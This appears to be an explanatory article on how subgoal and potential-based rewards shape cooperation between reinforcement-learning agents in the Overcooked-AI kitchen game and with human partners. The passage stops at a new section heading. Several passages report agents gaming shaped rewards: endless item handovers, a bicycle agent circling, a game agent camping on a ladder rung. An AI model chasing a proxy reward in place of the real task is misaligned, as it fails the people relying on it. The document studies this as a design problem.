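# Reward specification in cooperative multi-agent learning and compatibility with human partners

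## What is a subgoal reward, and how do agents learn to cooperate with one?

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, two or more programs (agents) learn by trial and error to do a task together. The designer writes a reward, a number that the agents collect as they act, and a learning algorithm adjusts their behaviour so that they collect more of it. Reward specification means deciding what earns a reward and how much. If the team is rewarded only for finishing the task, agents that begin by acting at random almost never receive the reward, because they almost never finish. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for steps along the way. These speed up learning, but they can also affect which way of working together the agents settle on, which matters a good deal if a person will later replace one of them.

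### The game in words and symbols

The usual model is a two-player Markov game with a common payoff. At each step, both players see the current state of the world and act at the same time. In a kitchen game, the state includes where the two cooks stand, what they hold and how full the pots are. The current state and the two actions determine the probability of each possible next state. Earlier states and actions make no difference, which is what "Markov" means. Both players receive the same reward.

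Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, write such a game as a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$ for each player, a transition function $P$ and a reward function $R$. A policy $\pi_i$ is player $i$'s rule for acting: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a pair of policies is its expected discounted return,

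$$J(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a^1_t,a^2_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes late rewards count for less. At $\gamma=0.99$, a common choice, a reward 50 timesteps away counts for about 0.6 of the same reward now.

A best response to a given partner is the policy that earns the most with that partner. In symbols, $\pi_1$ is a best response to $\pi_2$ if $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)\ge J(\pi_1',\pi_2)$ for every alternative $\pi_1'$. In a Nash equilibrium each policy is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing alone:

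$$J(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)\ge J(\pi_1',\pi_2^*)\;\;\text{for all }\pi_1',\qquad J(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)\ge J(\pi_1^*,\pi_2')\;\;\text{for all }\pi_2'.$$

With a common payoff, the best pair of policies is always an equilibrium, but an equilibrium is not always the best pair. A toy game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows this. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same one, they get 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they get nothing. Both players pulling the 0.9 lever is still an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone gets zero. Each of the ten levers therefore gives an equilibrium, nine of them equally good, and a player can't tell from the definition of equilibrium which one the stranger will choose.

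### Overcooked-AI

Much of the research on cooperating with new partners uses Overcooked-AI, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. It is a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen laid out on a grid. At each timestep, a cook moves up, down, left or right, waits, or interacts with the tile in front of it. The cooks put three onions in a pot, and the soup cooks for 20 timesteps. One of them then takes the soup out with a dish and delivers it to the serving counter, which earns the team 20 points. They repeat this as often as they can within the time limit, which was 400 timesteps in the original experiments.

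The original game has five layouts, and they test different things:

- *Cramped Room* is a small shared space in which the cooks easily collide.
- *Asymmetric Advantages* gives each cook its own work area, with two pots between them that both can reach. One cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver, so the pair does best when each plays to its strengths.
- *Coordination Ring* is a tight loop with the pots in one corner and the ingredients, dishes and serving counter in the opposite one. The cooks travel back and forth all the time and have to agree on a direction.
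- *Forced Coordination* separates the cooks. Neither can serve a soup alone, so they need a joint plan, but they cannot bump into each other.
- *Counter Circuit* is a longer loop around a central counter. Carrying onions all the way round works; passing them across the counter is faster, and less obvious.

Later versions add tomatoes and mixed recipes. In some, a full pot does not start cooking by itself. For example, the game instructions in *ToM2Vec* (2026), which presents a method for coordinating several agents, include an extra empty-handed interaction to start the cooking.

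### Why the delivery reward is hard to learn from

The delivery reward is the task reward, also called the sparse reward. Earning the first one takes nine interactions, or ten where the cooks must also start the pot. Each of the three onions must be picked up and put in the pot, which takes six interactions, and picking up a dish, filling it with soup and delivering it takes three more. The cooks also have to walk and turn a good deal between interactions, and the soup takes 20 timesteps to cook once the onions are in. In Forced Coordination, one cook has the onions and dishes while the other has the pots and the serving counter. Every onion and dish has to cross the counter between them, which adds two interactions per item and raises the total from nine to 17.

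An untrained agent picks among its six actions more or less at random. Even if a cook always stood at the right tile, facing the right way and holding the right thing, the chance that it would press "interact" at the first opportunity all nine times would be $(1/6)^9$, about one in ten million. This rough estimate exaggerates the difficulty because the cooks get many tries in an episode and a half-filled pot keeps its onions, but it also leaves out the walking, which is most of what the cooks have to do.

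Most of the studies here use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which plays a batch of episodes and then makes actions that led to more reward than expected more likely. If every episode in the batch ends with zero reward, no action looks better than any other, so PPO has nothing to reinforce. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) reports that plain PPO could not learn Forced Coordination from the delivery reward alone within a million timesteps. A million is not many, though. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, train most of their agents for 30 million. The result is therefore evidence that learning from deliveries alone is slow in the layout where it is hardest, but does not prove that it is impossible.

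### Subgoal rewards

A subgoal reward, also called a shaping reward, is an extra reward for an intermediate event. Carroll and colleagues rewarded three events in Overcooked-AI: putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while a soup is cooking, and taking a soup out of the pot with a dish. Kang and colleagues give 3, 3 and 5 points for such events, in addition to 20 points for a delivery. With these rewards, an agent gets its first useful signal after two correct interactions instead of nine. The signal is also immediate, so it isn't discounted over the cooking time and the walk to the counter.

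The usual form adds a weighted sum of event features to the task reward:

$$r_i(s,a^1,a^2)=R(s,a^1,a^2)+\eta\sum_k w_k\,\phi_{i,k}(s,a^1,a^2).$$

Here $\phi_{i,k}$ is 1 if agent $i$ has just caused event $k$ and 0 otherwise. The event weight $w_k$ sets how much event $k$ is worth, and $\eta$ scales all the weights. With the weights above and $\eta=1$, a cook who drops an onion in the pot gets 3 points at that timestep, and the other cook gets none.

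In many implementations, the agents share the task reward but not the subgoal rewards. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), which uses a similar cooking game called Burrito, splits the reward for a delivery equally between the agents, whoever made it, but rewards an agent for intermediate events only if its own action caused them. So while $\eta$ is above zero, each agent has its own incentive to be the one who places the onion, and the agents are not playing a common-payoff game.

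Designers usually make subgoal rewards temporary. In the Burrito game, $\eta$ shrinks towards zero during training, so by the end the agents learn almost entirely from deliveries. Carroll and colleagues reduced their subgoal rewards linearly. In plain self-play training, the rewards reached zero after 2.5 million timesteps on four of the layouts and after 3.5 million on Coordination Ring. Not every study phases the rewards out, and the weights also vary. Players in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) get one point for each tomato they put in the pot and nothing for handling dishes. *VS-Bench* (2025), which tests vision-language models as players and uses subgoal rewards to measure their progress, gives 2 points per event and only 10 for the delivery. Adding up the rewards for one three-ingredient soup under each scheme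 shows how far they differ.

| Scheme | Subgoal points per soup | Delivery points | Subgoal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 3 × 3 + 3 + 5 = 17 | 20 | 46% |
| *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity* | 3 × 1 = 3 | 20 | 13% |
| *VS-Bench* | 5 × 2 = 10 | 10 | 50% |

The list of rewarded events isn't fixed either. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) includes rewards for just being close to a pot, a soup or the dish dispenser, and lets each weight range from 0 to 10. No scheme is correct according to the rules of the game, and each is someone's guess at what will help the agents learn.

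### Learning with a partner

In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself as its partners. In the notation above, the algorithm controls both policies and searches for the pair that maximises $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$. It needs no human data, and Hu and colleagues note that if it converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium. That is enough to produce a superhuman player in chess or Go, but in a cooperative game it does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach.

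A convention is one of several workable joint strategies, and it succeeds only if both partners follow it. Driving on the left and always going clockwise round Coordination Ring are both conventions. Self-play picks conventions more or less by accident. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes robots that learn to avoid each other by swerving left or right, depending on the training run. Each robot gets past its training partner, but robots from different runs crash half the time.

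Cross-play exposes this by pairing agents from separate training runs, which typically differ only in the random seed, and scoring them together. For plain self-play agents, Kang and colleagues report mean scores of 253 in self-play and 187 in cross-play in Cramped Room, 287 and 41 in Coordination Ring, 158 and 32 in Counter Circuit, and 200 and 10 in Forced Coordination. In Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can work in its own area, cross-play scores were generally high for every method they tried. The losses are largest where a pair has to agree on something, as one would expect if conventions are the cause. Some of the loss probably occurs because an unfamiliar partner brings about states that the agent never met in training, where a neural network can behave badly even when no convention is involved.

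Zero-shot coordination means working well with a new partner from the first episode. Hu and colleagues used the term narrowly, for partners all trained with the same learning method, whose designers may agree on that method but not on a strategy. In the game with the odd lever, their method, other-play, picks the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out. Two players who each choose blindly among the nine full-value levers match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. Most later work uses the term more broadly and includes people among the new partners. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, write the aim as a high expected return over a population of partners, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_2\sim D}[J(\pi_1,\pi_2)]$, tested on partners that the agent did not meet in training. The distinction matters for human partners,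 who have their own habits. According to *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024), methods for the narrow version are designed to avoid specialised conventions, and fail with partners who use them.

Behaviour cloning produces a human proxy, a program that takes the place of a person, by recording people playing and training a classifier to predict their next action from the current situation. Carroll and colleagues used 12 to 17 recorded games per layout. They trained one model on half of the data to serve as a training partner, and a second model on the other half to stand in for a person in tests. Clones can be poor proxies, and these sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action after three timesteps in the same place. The clones also scored well below average human players in Forced Coordination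 and Counter Circuit.

### The designer's problem

Designers add subgoal rewards to shorten training, then fade them out on a schedule meant to make them harmless. But these rewards are strongest early in training, when the agents are also working out who fetches, who cooks and who delivers. If the agents have reached an equilibrium by the time the subgoal rewards reach zero, neither gains by changing its strategy alone, so the task reward gives them little incentive to change, even if a better or more natural division of labour exists. Potential-based shaping, a special type of subgoal reward, is guaranteed to preserve which strategies are best, but giving a fixed number of points for onions and dishes has no such guarantee.

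Some evidence suggests that the weights on subgoal rewards do more than speed up learning. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) tried a bonus for handing items over, which is a natural way to encourage cooperation. In some training runs the agents got stuck passing items back and forth for the bonus and made no progress on the soup, and in others they largely ignored it. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) lets people adjust event weights to encourage or discourage an agent's delivering, filling pots or plating, while the reward for the finished dish stays the same. Weights can presumably also shape an agent's role when nobody intends them to. Carroll and colleagues had already found that self-play agents trained with ordinary subgoal rewards did far better with themselves than with people. Their comparison could not show how much of that failure came from the weights and how much from self-play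 itself, because every agent in it that learned by reinforcement had subgoal rewards.

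## Which subgoal rewards leave the best joint strategies unchanged?

A fixed bonus for putting an onion in a pot is the cook's to keep, whatever becomes of the soup. Under potential-based shaping, the bonus works more like an advance that the cook pays back later. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which should be higher the closer the team is to finishing something. An agent that moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ then receives

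$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

on top of the task reward, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor the agent learns with. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this form in 1999 for a single agent, and Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, trace the extensions that followed.

Suppose the potential is 3 points for every onion in a pot, and $\gamma=0.99$. A cook who adds an onion gets $0.99\times 3=2.97$ points. While the onion stays there, the cook loses 0.03 points per timestep, because $0.99\times 3-3=-0.03$. When somebody takes the soup out, the potential drops and the cook loses 3 points. If that happens 30 timesteps after the onion went in, the discounted amounts are 2.97, −0.75 and −2.22, which add up to zero. The cook still gets an immediate reward for adding the onion, but its total discounted reward doesn't change.

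### Why the bonuses cancel

The same thing happens with any potential and any sequence of states. Over an episode of $N$ timesteps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)]+[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)]+\dots+[\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\gamma^{N-1}\Phi(s_{N-1})].$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

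$$\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the episode never ends, the first term goes to zero (for $\gamma<1$ and a bounded potential), leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent can't influence where it starts, so the shaping subtracts the same constant from every policy's return and leaves the differences between policies unchanged.

The argument also works from any later state. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping changes this to $Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. Because $\Phi(s)$ does not depend on the action, the best action remains best.

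Real episodes end, and the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ can then change which strategies are best, because the agent can influence the final state. With the potential above, three onions left in a pot at the end of a 400-timestep game are worth only about 0.16 points when discounted to the first timestep. But with ten timesteps left, they are worth about 8 points, which gives a cook a reason to fill a pot even though the onions have no time to cook. The remedy, which Forbes and colleagues credit to a 2017 paper by Grześ, is to set the potential to zero in the last state, whatever that state is.

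The discount factor in $F$ must also match the one in the learning algorithm. If the designer computes $F$ with a factor of 1 while the agent learns with 0.95, the potentials no longer cancel. What remains is 5% of the potential of every state the agent enters, at every timestep, so the agent gains by lingering where the potential is high. Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *SAT-MARL*, used this same mismatch in most of their experiments with a simulated factory. In one scenario they matched the factors and moved the agents to a state with zero potential at the end of each episode, and they concluded that the mismatch hardly mattered in their case. The cancellation keeps the same policies optimal, but it doesn't guarantee that a given algorithm will find one. They also pointed out that nobody has proved that the deep networks they trained do so.

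### The theorem for two or more learners

If the partner's policy is fixed, the partner is part of the environment, and the other agent has a single-agent problem. Potential-based shaping does not change the ranking of policies in that problem, so the agent's best responses stay the same. In a Nash equilibrium, the policies are best responses to each other, so the equilibria stay the same too. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved this for any number of agents in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. Each agent can have its own potential, and some can have none.

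Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) also proved the converse in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. Any bonus that depends on the states before and after a move but is not potential-based changes the equilibria of at least one game.

Their counterexample has three states, and only one player has a real choice. From state 1, this player can go straight to state 3 or take a detour through state 2. Suppose the bonuses along the detour total $\Delta$ more than the bonus on the direct route. With a potential-based bonus, both routes would always earn the same total bonus, so $\Delta$ would be zero. Now let the task reward be $\Delta/2$ for going straight and zero everywhere else. The direct route is better by $\Delta/2$ on task reward alone, but adding the bonuses makes the detour better by $\Delta/2$. If $\Delta$ is 3 points, the player gives up a task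 reward of 1.5 to collect 3 more points in bonuses.

The converse shows only that such a game exists, so a bonus that fails the test can still be harmless in a particular kitchen. It can also leave the equilibria unchanged but do damage in another way.

### Two cooks and a bonus

In this invented example, cook A fetches onions and either passes them across the counter or carries them round to the pot. Cook B either waits at the pot or carries onions as well. Each cook picks one option for the whole episode. Every soup needs three onions and gives both cooks 20 points. The designer adds a bonus of $b$ points for whoever puts an onion in the pot. The example omits discounting to keep the numbers simple.

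| Cook A / cook B | Soups | Onions potted by A, B | Points each without a bonus | A, B at $b=3$ | A, B at $b=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| passes / waits | 6 | 0, 18 | 120 | 120, 174 | 120, 192 |
| carries / carries | 5 | 9, 6 | 100 | 127, 118 | 136, 124 |
| passes / carries | 3 | 0, 9 | 60 | 60, 87 | 60, 96 |
| carries / waits | 2 | 6, 0 | 40 | 58, 40 | 64, 40 |

Without a bonus, there are two equilibria. In the better one, A passes onions and B waits for them, which earns 120 points. In the other, both carry, which earns 100. Neither player gains by switching alone from carrying, because A would drop to 60 by passing to a partner who isn't waiting, and B would drop to 40 by waiting for onions that A doesn't pass.

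At $b=3$, the bonus Kang and colleagues give for an onion, both arrangements are still equilibria, but the cooks disagree about which is better. A gets 127 points when both carry and 120 when it passes, so A prefers that both carry, even though this makes fewer soups. B gets 118 points when both carry and 174 when A passes, so B prefers that A pass. Without the bonus, both cooks prefer that A pass. A's preference changes once $b$ exceeds about 2.2.

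The bonus also affects what the cooks learn before they settle on a joint strategy. Say that B, early in training, waits half the time. Without a bonus, A averages 90 points by passing and 70 by carrying, so it learns to pass. At $b=3$, passing still averages 90, but carrying averages 92.5. Without a bonus, passing averages more than carrying if B waits more than a third of the time. That threshold rises to 52% at $b=3$ and 58% at $b=4$. The bonus also makes waiting slightly better for B, but this effect is much smaller. B does better by waiting if A passes more than half the time without a bonus, or more than 47% of the time at $b=4$.

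To compare the two equilibria, game theorists multiply the points A would lose by switching alone by the points B would lose by switching alone. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant, which roughly means it is the safer choice for players who are unsure what the other will do. At $b=4$, the product is $56\times 96=5376$ for passing and waiting, and $76\times 84=6384$ for carrying and carrying. Without a bonus, the products were 4800 and 2400, so the bonus has changed which equilibrium is risk-dominant. The change happens at about $b=3.2$.

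This matters because players who learn separately, with some randomness in their choices, can end up in the risk-dominant equilibrium even when another equilibrium gives everyone a higher reward. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists this as one of the ways multi-agent learning differs from single-agent learning. However, such results are for particular learning rules, and PPO with neural networks may behave differently. Risk dominance is a reason to expect some training runs at $b=4$ to end in the lower-reward equilibrium, but it isn't enough to predict how many.

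Above $b=13.3$, passing and waiting is no longer an equilibrium. At $b=14$, a cook A who stops passing and carries its own onions past a waiting partner gets 124 points instead of 120, although the team makes two soups instead of six. The 13.3 threshold is two thirds of the value of a delivery, far above the usual weight for an onion. So at realistic weights, checking whether the good equilibrium still exists would miss most of the bonus's effect in this example.

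### Two ways to repair the bonus

The designer could give the onion bonus to both cooks, whichever of them potted the onion. Every soup uses three onions, so each cook would get $20+3b$ points per soup instead of 20. At $b=3$ the four payoffs become 174, 145, 87 and 58, which are the original payoffs multiplied by 1.45. The cooks therefore agree again on the original ranking, and passing and waiting is risk-dominant by the same two-to-one ratio as without the bonus.

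A shared bonus for potting onions works only because teams that pot more onions also finish more soups. A shared bonus for picking up an onion would be unsafe, because a cook could repeatedly put the onion down and pick it up again, and the team would be rewarded every time. Sharing rewards also slows learning, since a cook now gets points for things its partner did. Ritz and colleagues observe the same problem in their factory, where agents with a common reward cannot directly link the feedback to their own actions, at least early in training.

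The other repair turns the bonus into a potential. Each cook has a potential of $b$ points for every onion in a pot that this cook put there, so the state has to record who potted each onion. A cook gains $b$ for potting an onion and loses that $b$ when anyone takes the soup out of the pot. If the pots start empty and the potential is set to zero at the end, each cook's bonuses sum to zero in all four rows of the table. The payoffs are again 120, 100, 60 and 40, and each cook still gets an immediate signal for its own action.

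### Why learning can still end somewhere else

A potential-based bonus leaves both equilibria in place, including the worse one. The theorem doesn't determine which one the cooks will learn, and the bonus can affect that. As Devlin and Kudenko noted alongside their proof, shaping changes what an agent tries, which changes what all the agents experience, so the group may converge to a different equilibrium than it would have without shaping.

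Q-learning keeps a table of estimates of $Q(s,a)$ and corrects them after every step. Suppose one agent learns with a potential-based bonus, while another gets no bonus but has $\Phi(s)$ added to its initial estimates. Given the same experiences, both tables receive identical corrections, so they always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for all actions in a state. If the agents choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, as most do, they behave identically, and the bonus has the same effect as changing the initial estimates.

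With enough experience, an agent's initial estimates stop affecting its behaviour if it learns alone, but their effect may last when two agents learn together. If the initial estimates lead A to carry onions in the first thousand episodes, B learns to work with a partner who carries, and by the time A's estimates are accurate, carrying is A's best response. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the equilibrium theorem to potentials that change during training, provided that each bonus uses the potentials of the two states at the times the agent visited them. Shaping with changing potentials is no longer equivalent to setting initial estimates. They note that the resulting differences in behaviour are temporary for a single agent under standard conditions but can persist in a group.

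A designer can use shaping deliberately to steer agents toward a better equilibrium. According to Devlin and Kudenko, earlier applications of potential-based shaping made groups more likely to reach one. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* tests potentials that encourage players to take on specific roles in RoboCup KeepAway, a simulated football exercise. But a poor potential can steer agents toward a worse equilibrium, and Ritz and colleagues summarise the literature as showing that shaping may raise or lower performance. Nothing in the theorem makes agents more likely to reach the equilibrium that a person would find natural. Two conventions that earn the same reward still do so after shaping, and which one the agents learn depends on the potential, the algorithm and chance.

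### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

In the two-cook example, the cooks make soup in both equilibria, but a bonus can also stop an agent from pursuing the task. Forbes and colleagues cite a 1998 paper by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent riding a simulated bicycle earned points for moving towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, because it gained points when it approached the goal and lost none when it moved away. With a potential-based bonus, it would have lost as many points moving away as it had gained moving closer.

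*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) reduces this kind of failure to a problem with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0, because each attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability $\epsilon$. A successful attempt takes it to an instrumental state, which has a reward of −1 per timestep and is useful only as a step towards the goal. There the agent can stay or move on to the goal state, which gives a large reward $M$ and returns the agent to the common state.

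Take $M=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$. An agent that always moves on needs 102 timesteps per round on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per timestep. Suppose the designer tries to encourage progress by giving 5 points per timestep in the instrumental state, a twentieth of the goal reward. Under this new reward, an agent that always moves on earns about 1.03 per timestep, while one that stays in the instrumental state forever earns 5. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per timestep, the worst possible.

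Marklund and colleagues prove that this does not depend on the particular bonus. Let $r$ be the true reward of each state and $V_*$ its value, which measures how much future reward one can expect from there. They consider any designed reward $\hat r$ that mixes the two,

$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*,$$

up to a change of scale and a constant. Here $\beta$ measures how far the designer has confused being useful with being good in itself. However small $\beta$ is, if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough, every policy that is best under $\hat r$ stays in the instrumental state.

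$V_*$ is also a recommended potential in the theory of potential-based shaping. Lu and colleagues show that if the potential equals the equilibrium value of each state, an agent only has to look at its next reward to choose well. Potential-based shaping rewards the agent for the change in value when it moves. Using $V_*$ directly as a reward can be disastrous because the agent then receives the state's full value on every visit.

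The same confusion can arise without a hand-written bonus. People often prefer one outcome to another because of what they expect to follow from it, and a reward function fitted to their choices may then give points for that expectation. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ibarz and others in which an agent trained on such a reward in the video game Montezuma's Revenge stayed on the top rung of a ladder. The agent had to climb the ladder to reach a key, but it could collect the learned reward on the top rung indefinitely.

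They consider an environment vulnerable when the states with high reward are hard to revisit and some states with high value but low reward are easy to revisit. Overcooked meets the first condition because every delivery takes a long chain of steps. Whether it meets the second depends on which event earns the bonus. A cook can't take an onion back out of the pot, and a full pot accepts no more until somebody empties it, so a team that never serves soup soon runs out of onion bonuses. Handing an item to a partner has no such limit, which is consistent with the endless handovers in *Beyond Partner Diversity*.

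The proof covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of mixing is probably too strict for real settings. Their result shows that a small bonus can ruin performance, but not how often this happens with ordinary subgoal rewards.

### Fading the bonus out

Most designers in this field fade the bonus out during training rather than share it or convert it into a potential. Forbes and colleagues describe a formal version called PIES, from a 2022 paper by Behboudian and others. Fading restores the original objective and its best policies and equilibria, whatever form the bonus had. But the agent has to spend part of its training without the bonus, so the designer has to balance faster early learning against enough time on the real task.

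Agents can keep a joint strategy they learned under a bonus after the bonus fades to zero. Suppose the two cooks start at $b=14$ and learn the only equilibrium there, in which both carry. Once $b$ falls below 13.3, A passing while B waits becomes an equilibrium again, and at $b=0$ it is better for both. But at $b=0$, A would lose 40 points per episode by switching alone, and B would lose 60. Even if B tries waiting in 5% of episodes, A averages 63 points by passing and 97 by carrying. So both cooks keep carrying, and they make five soups instead of six.

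In a real kitchen, unlike in this example, an agent can change its behavior a little at a time. For instance, it can leave a single onion on the counter when its partner happens to stand on the other side. Such small changes may gradually lead it to the better arrangement, but this probably depends on how much random exploration remains after the bonus ends.

There may be little time for that. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) lists settings for HSP and MEP, two methods that train an agent with a varied pool of partners. The subgoal rewards fade over 10 million timesteps, the full length of the training run, so they reach zero only as training ends.

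The obvious way to avoid such leftover habits is to train on the task reward alone from the start. Wang and colleagues tried this with HSP and MEP, and compared the results with those from the usual faded subgoal rewards. They tested the agents with partners not seen in training, 10 on most layouts and 15 on one, and averaged the scores over three training runs. A score of 40 normally means two soups per episode.

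| Layout | MEP, task reward alone | MEP, faded subgoal rewards | HSP, task reward alone | HSP, faded subgoal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 133.5 | 127.4 | 130.9 | 134.0 |
| Coordination Ring | 4.6 | 40.3 | 10.2 | 41.1 |
| Coordination Ring with several recipes | 5.6 | 16.6 | −1.9 | 29.4 |
| Counter Circuit | 2.4 | 1.9 | 8.3 | 21.4 |
| Bothway Coordination | 13.1 | 22.8 | 41.8 | 55.0 |

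In Bothway Coordination, a variant of Forced Coordination, both cooks can reach the onions and pots, but only one can reach the dishes and the serving counter. The score can be negative because the version with several recipes deducts 10 points for a wrong soup.

In Coordination Ring, agents trained on the task reward alone deliver less than one soup per episode, while those also trained with faded subgoal rewards deliver about two. The subgoal rewards help in most of the other comparisons too, though HSP's result on Bothway Coordination varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 37 without subgoal rewards) that the difference may be due to chance. MEP failed on Counter Circuit with or without them. With 10 million timesteps of training, leaving out the subgoal rewards usually lowers performance far more than any bad habits they might cause.

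Asymmetric Advantages is the only layout where both methods learned well without subgoal rewards, so it is the only one where a harmful habit caused by those rewards would be easy to see. Scores there are about the same with and without them. This is only mildly reassuring, because conventions matter least in that layout. They matter a good deal in Coordination Ring, but the agents trained there on the task reward alone learned too little for a comparison to show how subgoal rewards affect conventions.

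The comparison is also limited because Wang and colleagues took the training partners from ready-made policies, many of which had learned from event rewards. Even the agents that received only the task reward probably learned alongside partners whose habits came from subgoal rewards. Wang and colleagues' own method, CooT, scores higher than HSP and MEP overall. They describe it as relying only on the task reward, but it learns by imitating recordings of agents that played with such partners. Neither result shows what conventions two agents would develop if subgoal rewards had played no part in their training.

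## How do the choice and weight of subgoal rewards change who does what?

If a bonus can push two cooks toward one division of labour, changing the bonus should change who does what. Researchers have tested this by varying which event earns points, how many it earns, and which agent receives them. The most informative experiments with people use a single agent that can play under many different event weights.

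### One policy for many weights

Behavior Shaping, the method in *Controllable Complementarity*, trains one self-play policy that takes its own event weights as an input. Each cook has a weight $w_1$ for delivering a soup, $w_2$ for putting an onion in the pot, and $w_3$ for filling a dish with soup. Training works as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, the program draws every weight at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
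2. At each timestep, the policy chooses a cook's action from what that cook observes and that cook's own weights. It doesn't get the partner's weights.
3. Both cooks receive 1 point for every delivery. A cook that causes one of the three events also receives the weight of that event, which may be negative.
4. PPO updates the policy, and the next episode starts with new weights.

After 500 million timesteps of this training, a user can set the weights by hand to get a cook that mostly delivers or one that mostly fills pots.

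The weights are large compared with the task reward. Ignoring discounting, a cook that makes and delivers a soup alone receives

$$1+w_1+3w_2+w_3.$$

With all weights at 1, the total is 6 points, only 1 of which comes from the shared delivery reward. With $w_2=-1$ and the others at zero, the total is −2, so a cook with those weights scores higher by leaving the pot empty, even if nobody else will fill it.

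The first experiment tested whether this training produces a good partner when nobody adjusts the agent's weights, which were set to zero. The researchers recruited 59 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online jobs. Each participant played a 45-second round with the Behavior Shaping agent and another with an ordinary self-play agent on the same layout, in random order, and picked the partner they preferred. They did this twice on each of the five original layouts. Teams with the Behavior Shaping agent delivered significantly more soups on every layout except Forced Coordination, and most participants preferred it on those four layouts.

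The researchers attribute the advantage to random weights giving the agent many kinds of partners to learn with. That is plausible, but random weights also change how often the agent itself earns points for intermediate steps, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The failure in Forced Coordination is easier to explain. The person passed onions and dishes across the counter, and the agent did everything at the pot. All three weights concern events at the pot, so varying them does not vary the behaviour of the cook who supplies the ingredients. The researchers add that the supplying cook learns less because its partner sometimes has no incentive to cook. As a rough guide to how often this happens, the expression above is negative in about 38% of episodes when the weights are drawn at random. In those episodes the cook at the pot loses reward by making soup, so the supplying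 cook earns nothing however well it passes the onions.

### What people did with the controls

In the second experiment, 116 people from the same marketplace could change the agent's weights. One control covered putting onions in the pot, and another covered filling and delivering dishes. Participants could set each to "Encourage" (a weight of 1), "Neutral" (0) or "Discourage" (−1).

Each participant played ten rounds on each of two layouts. They chose the agent's settings themselves in three rounds, saw randomly chosen settings on the screen in another three, and played with random settings that weren't displayed in three more. For the tenth round, they could pick any of these kinds of partner. The random settings never discouraged both activities, since the agent would then have had little reason to do anything. After every round, participants rated the agent on a 21-point scale.

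The estimates show how each condition changed the ratings when the score, layout and settings were the same. The first two rows show the difference from rounds with hidden settings.

| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random settings on display | +1.76 | +0.39 | +0.18 |
| Settings that the participant chose | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| Each additional delivery | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

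Seeing the settings made the agent seem more predictable, but not significantly more effective or enjoyable. Choosing the settings made it seem both more effective and more enjoyable, and improved the ratings slightly more than one additional delivery would have.

Participants also rated how well the agent followed its settings, and they apparently minded more when it ignored settings they had chosen than when it ignored random ones. Each extra point on this rating went with 0.73 more points for effectiveness when participants had chosen the settings, and 0.55 more when the settings were random.

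For the last round, participants were most likely to pick the partner they could control. In Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Cramped Room, they tended to encourage one activity and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better. In Forced Coordination, the vast majority encouraged both, because the agent had to do both. In Counter Circuit, participants were split between encouraging both and encouraging only the onions, and neither was the best setting.

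The researchers interpret these choices as a preference for a predictable partner, even if the team makes fewer soups. Another possible reason is that a partner that sticks to one job leaves the other to the person, who may enjoy having a job of their own. Participants also had only three rounds to try nine combinations of settings, so many may not have known which scored best.

### Who receives the points

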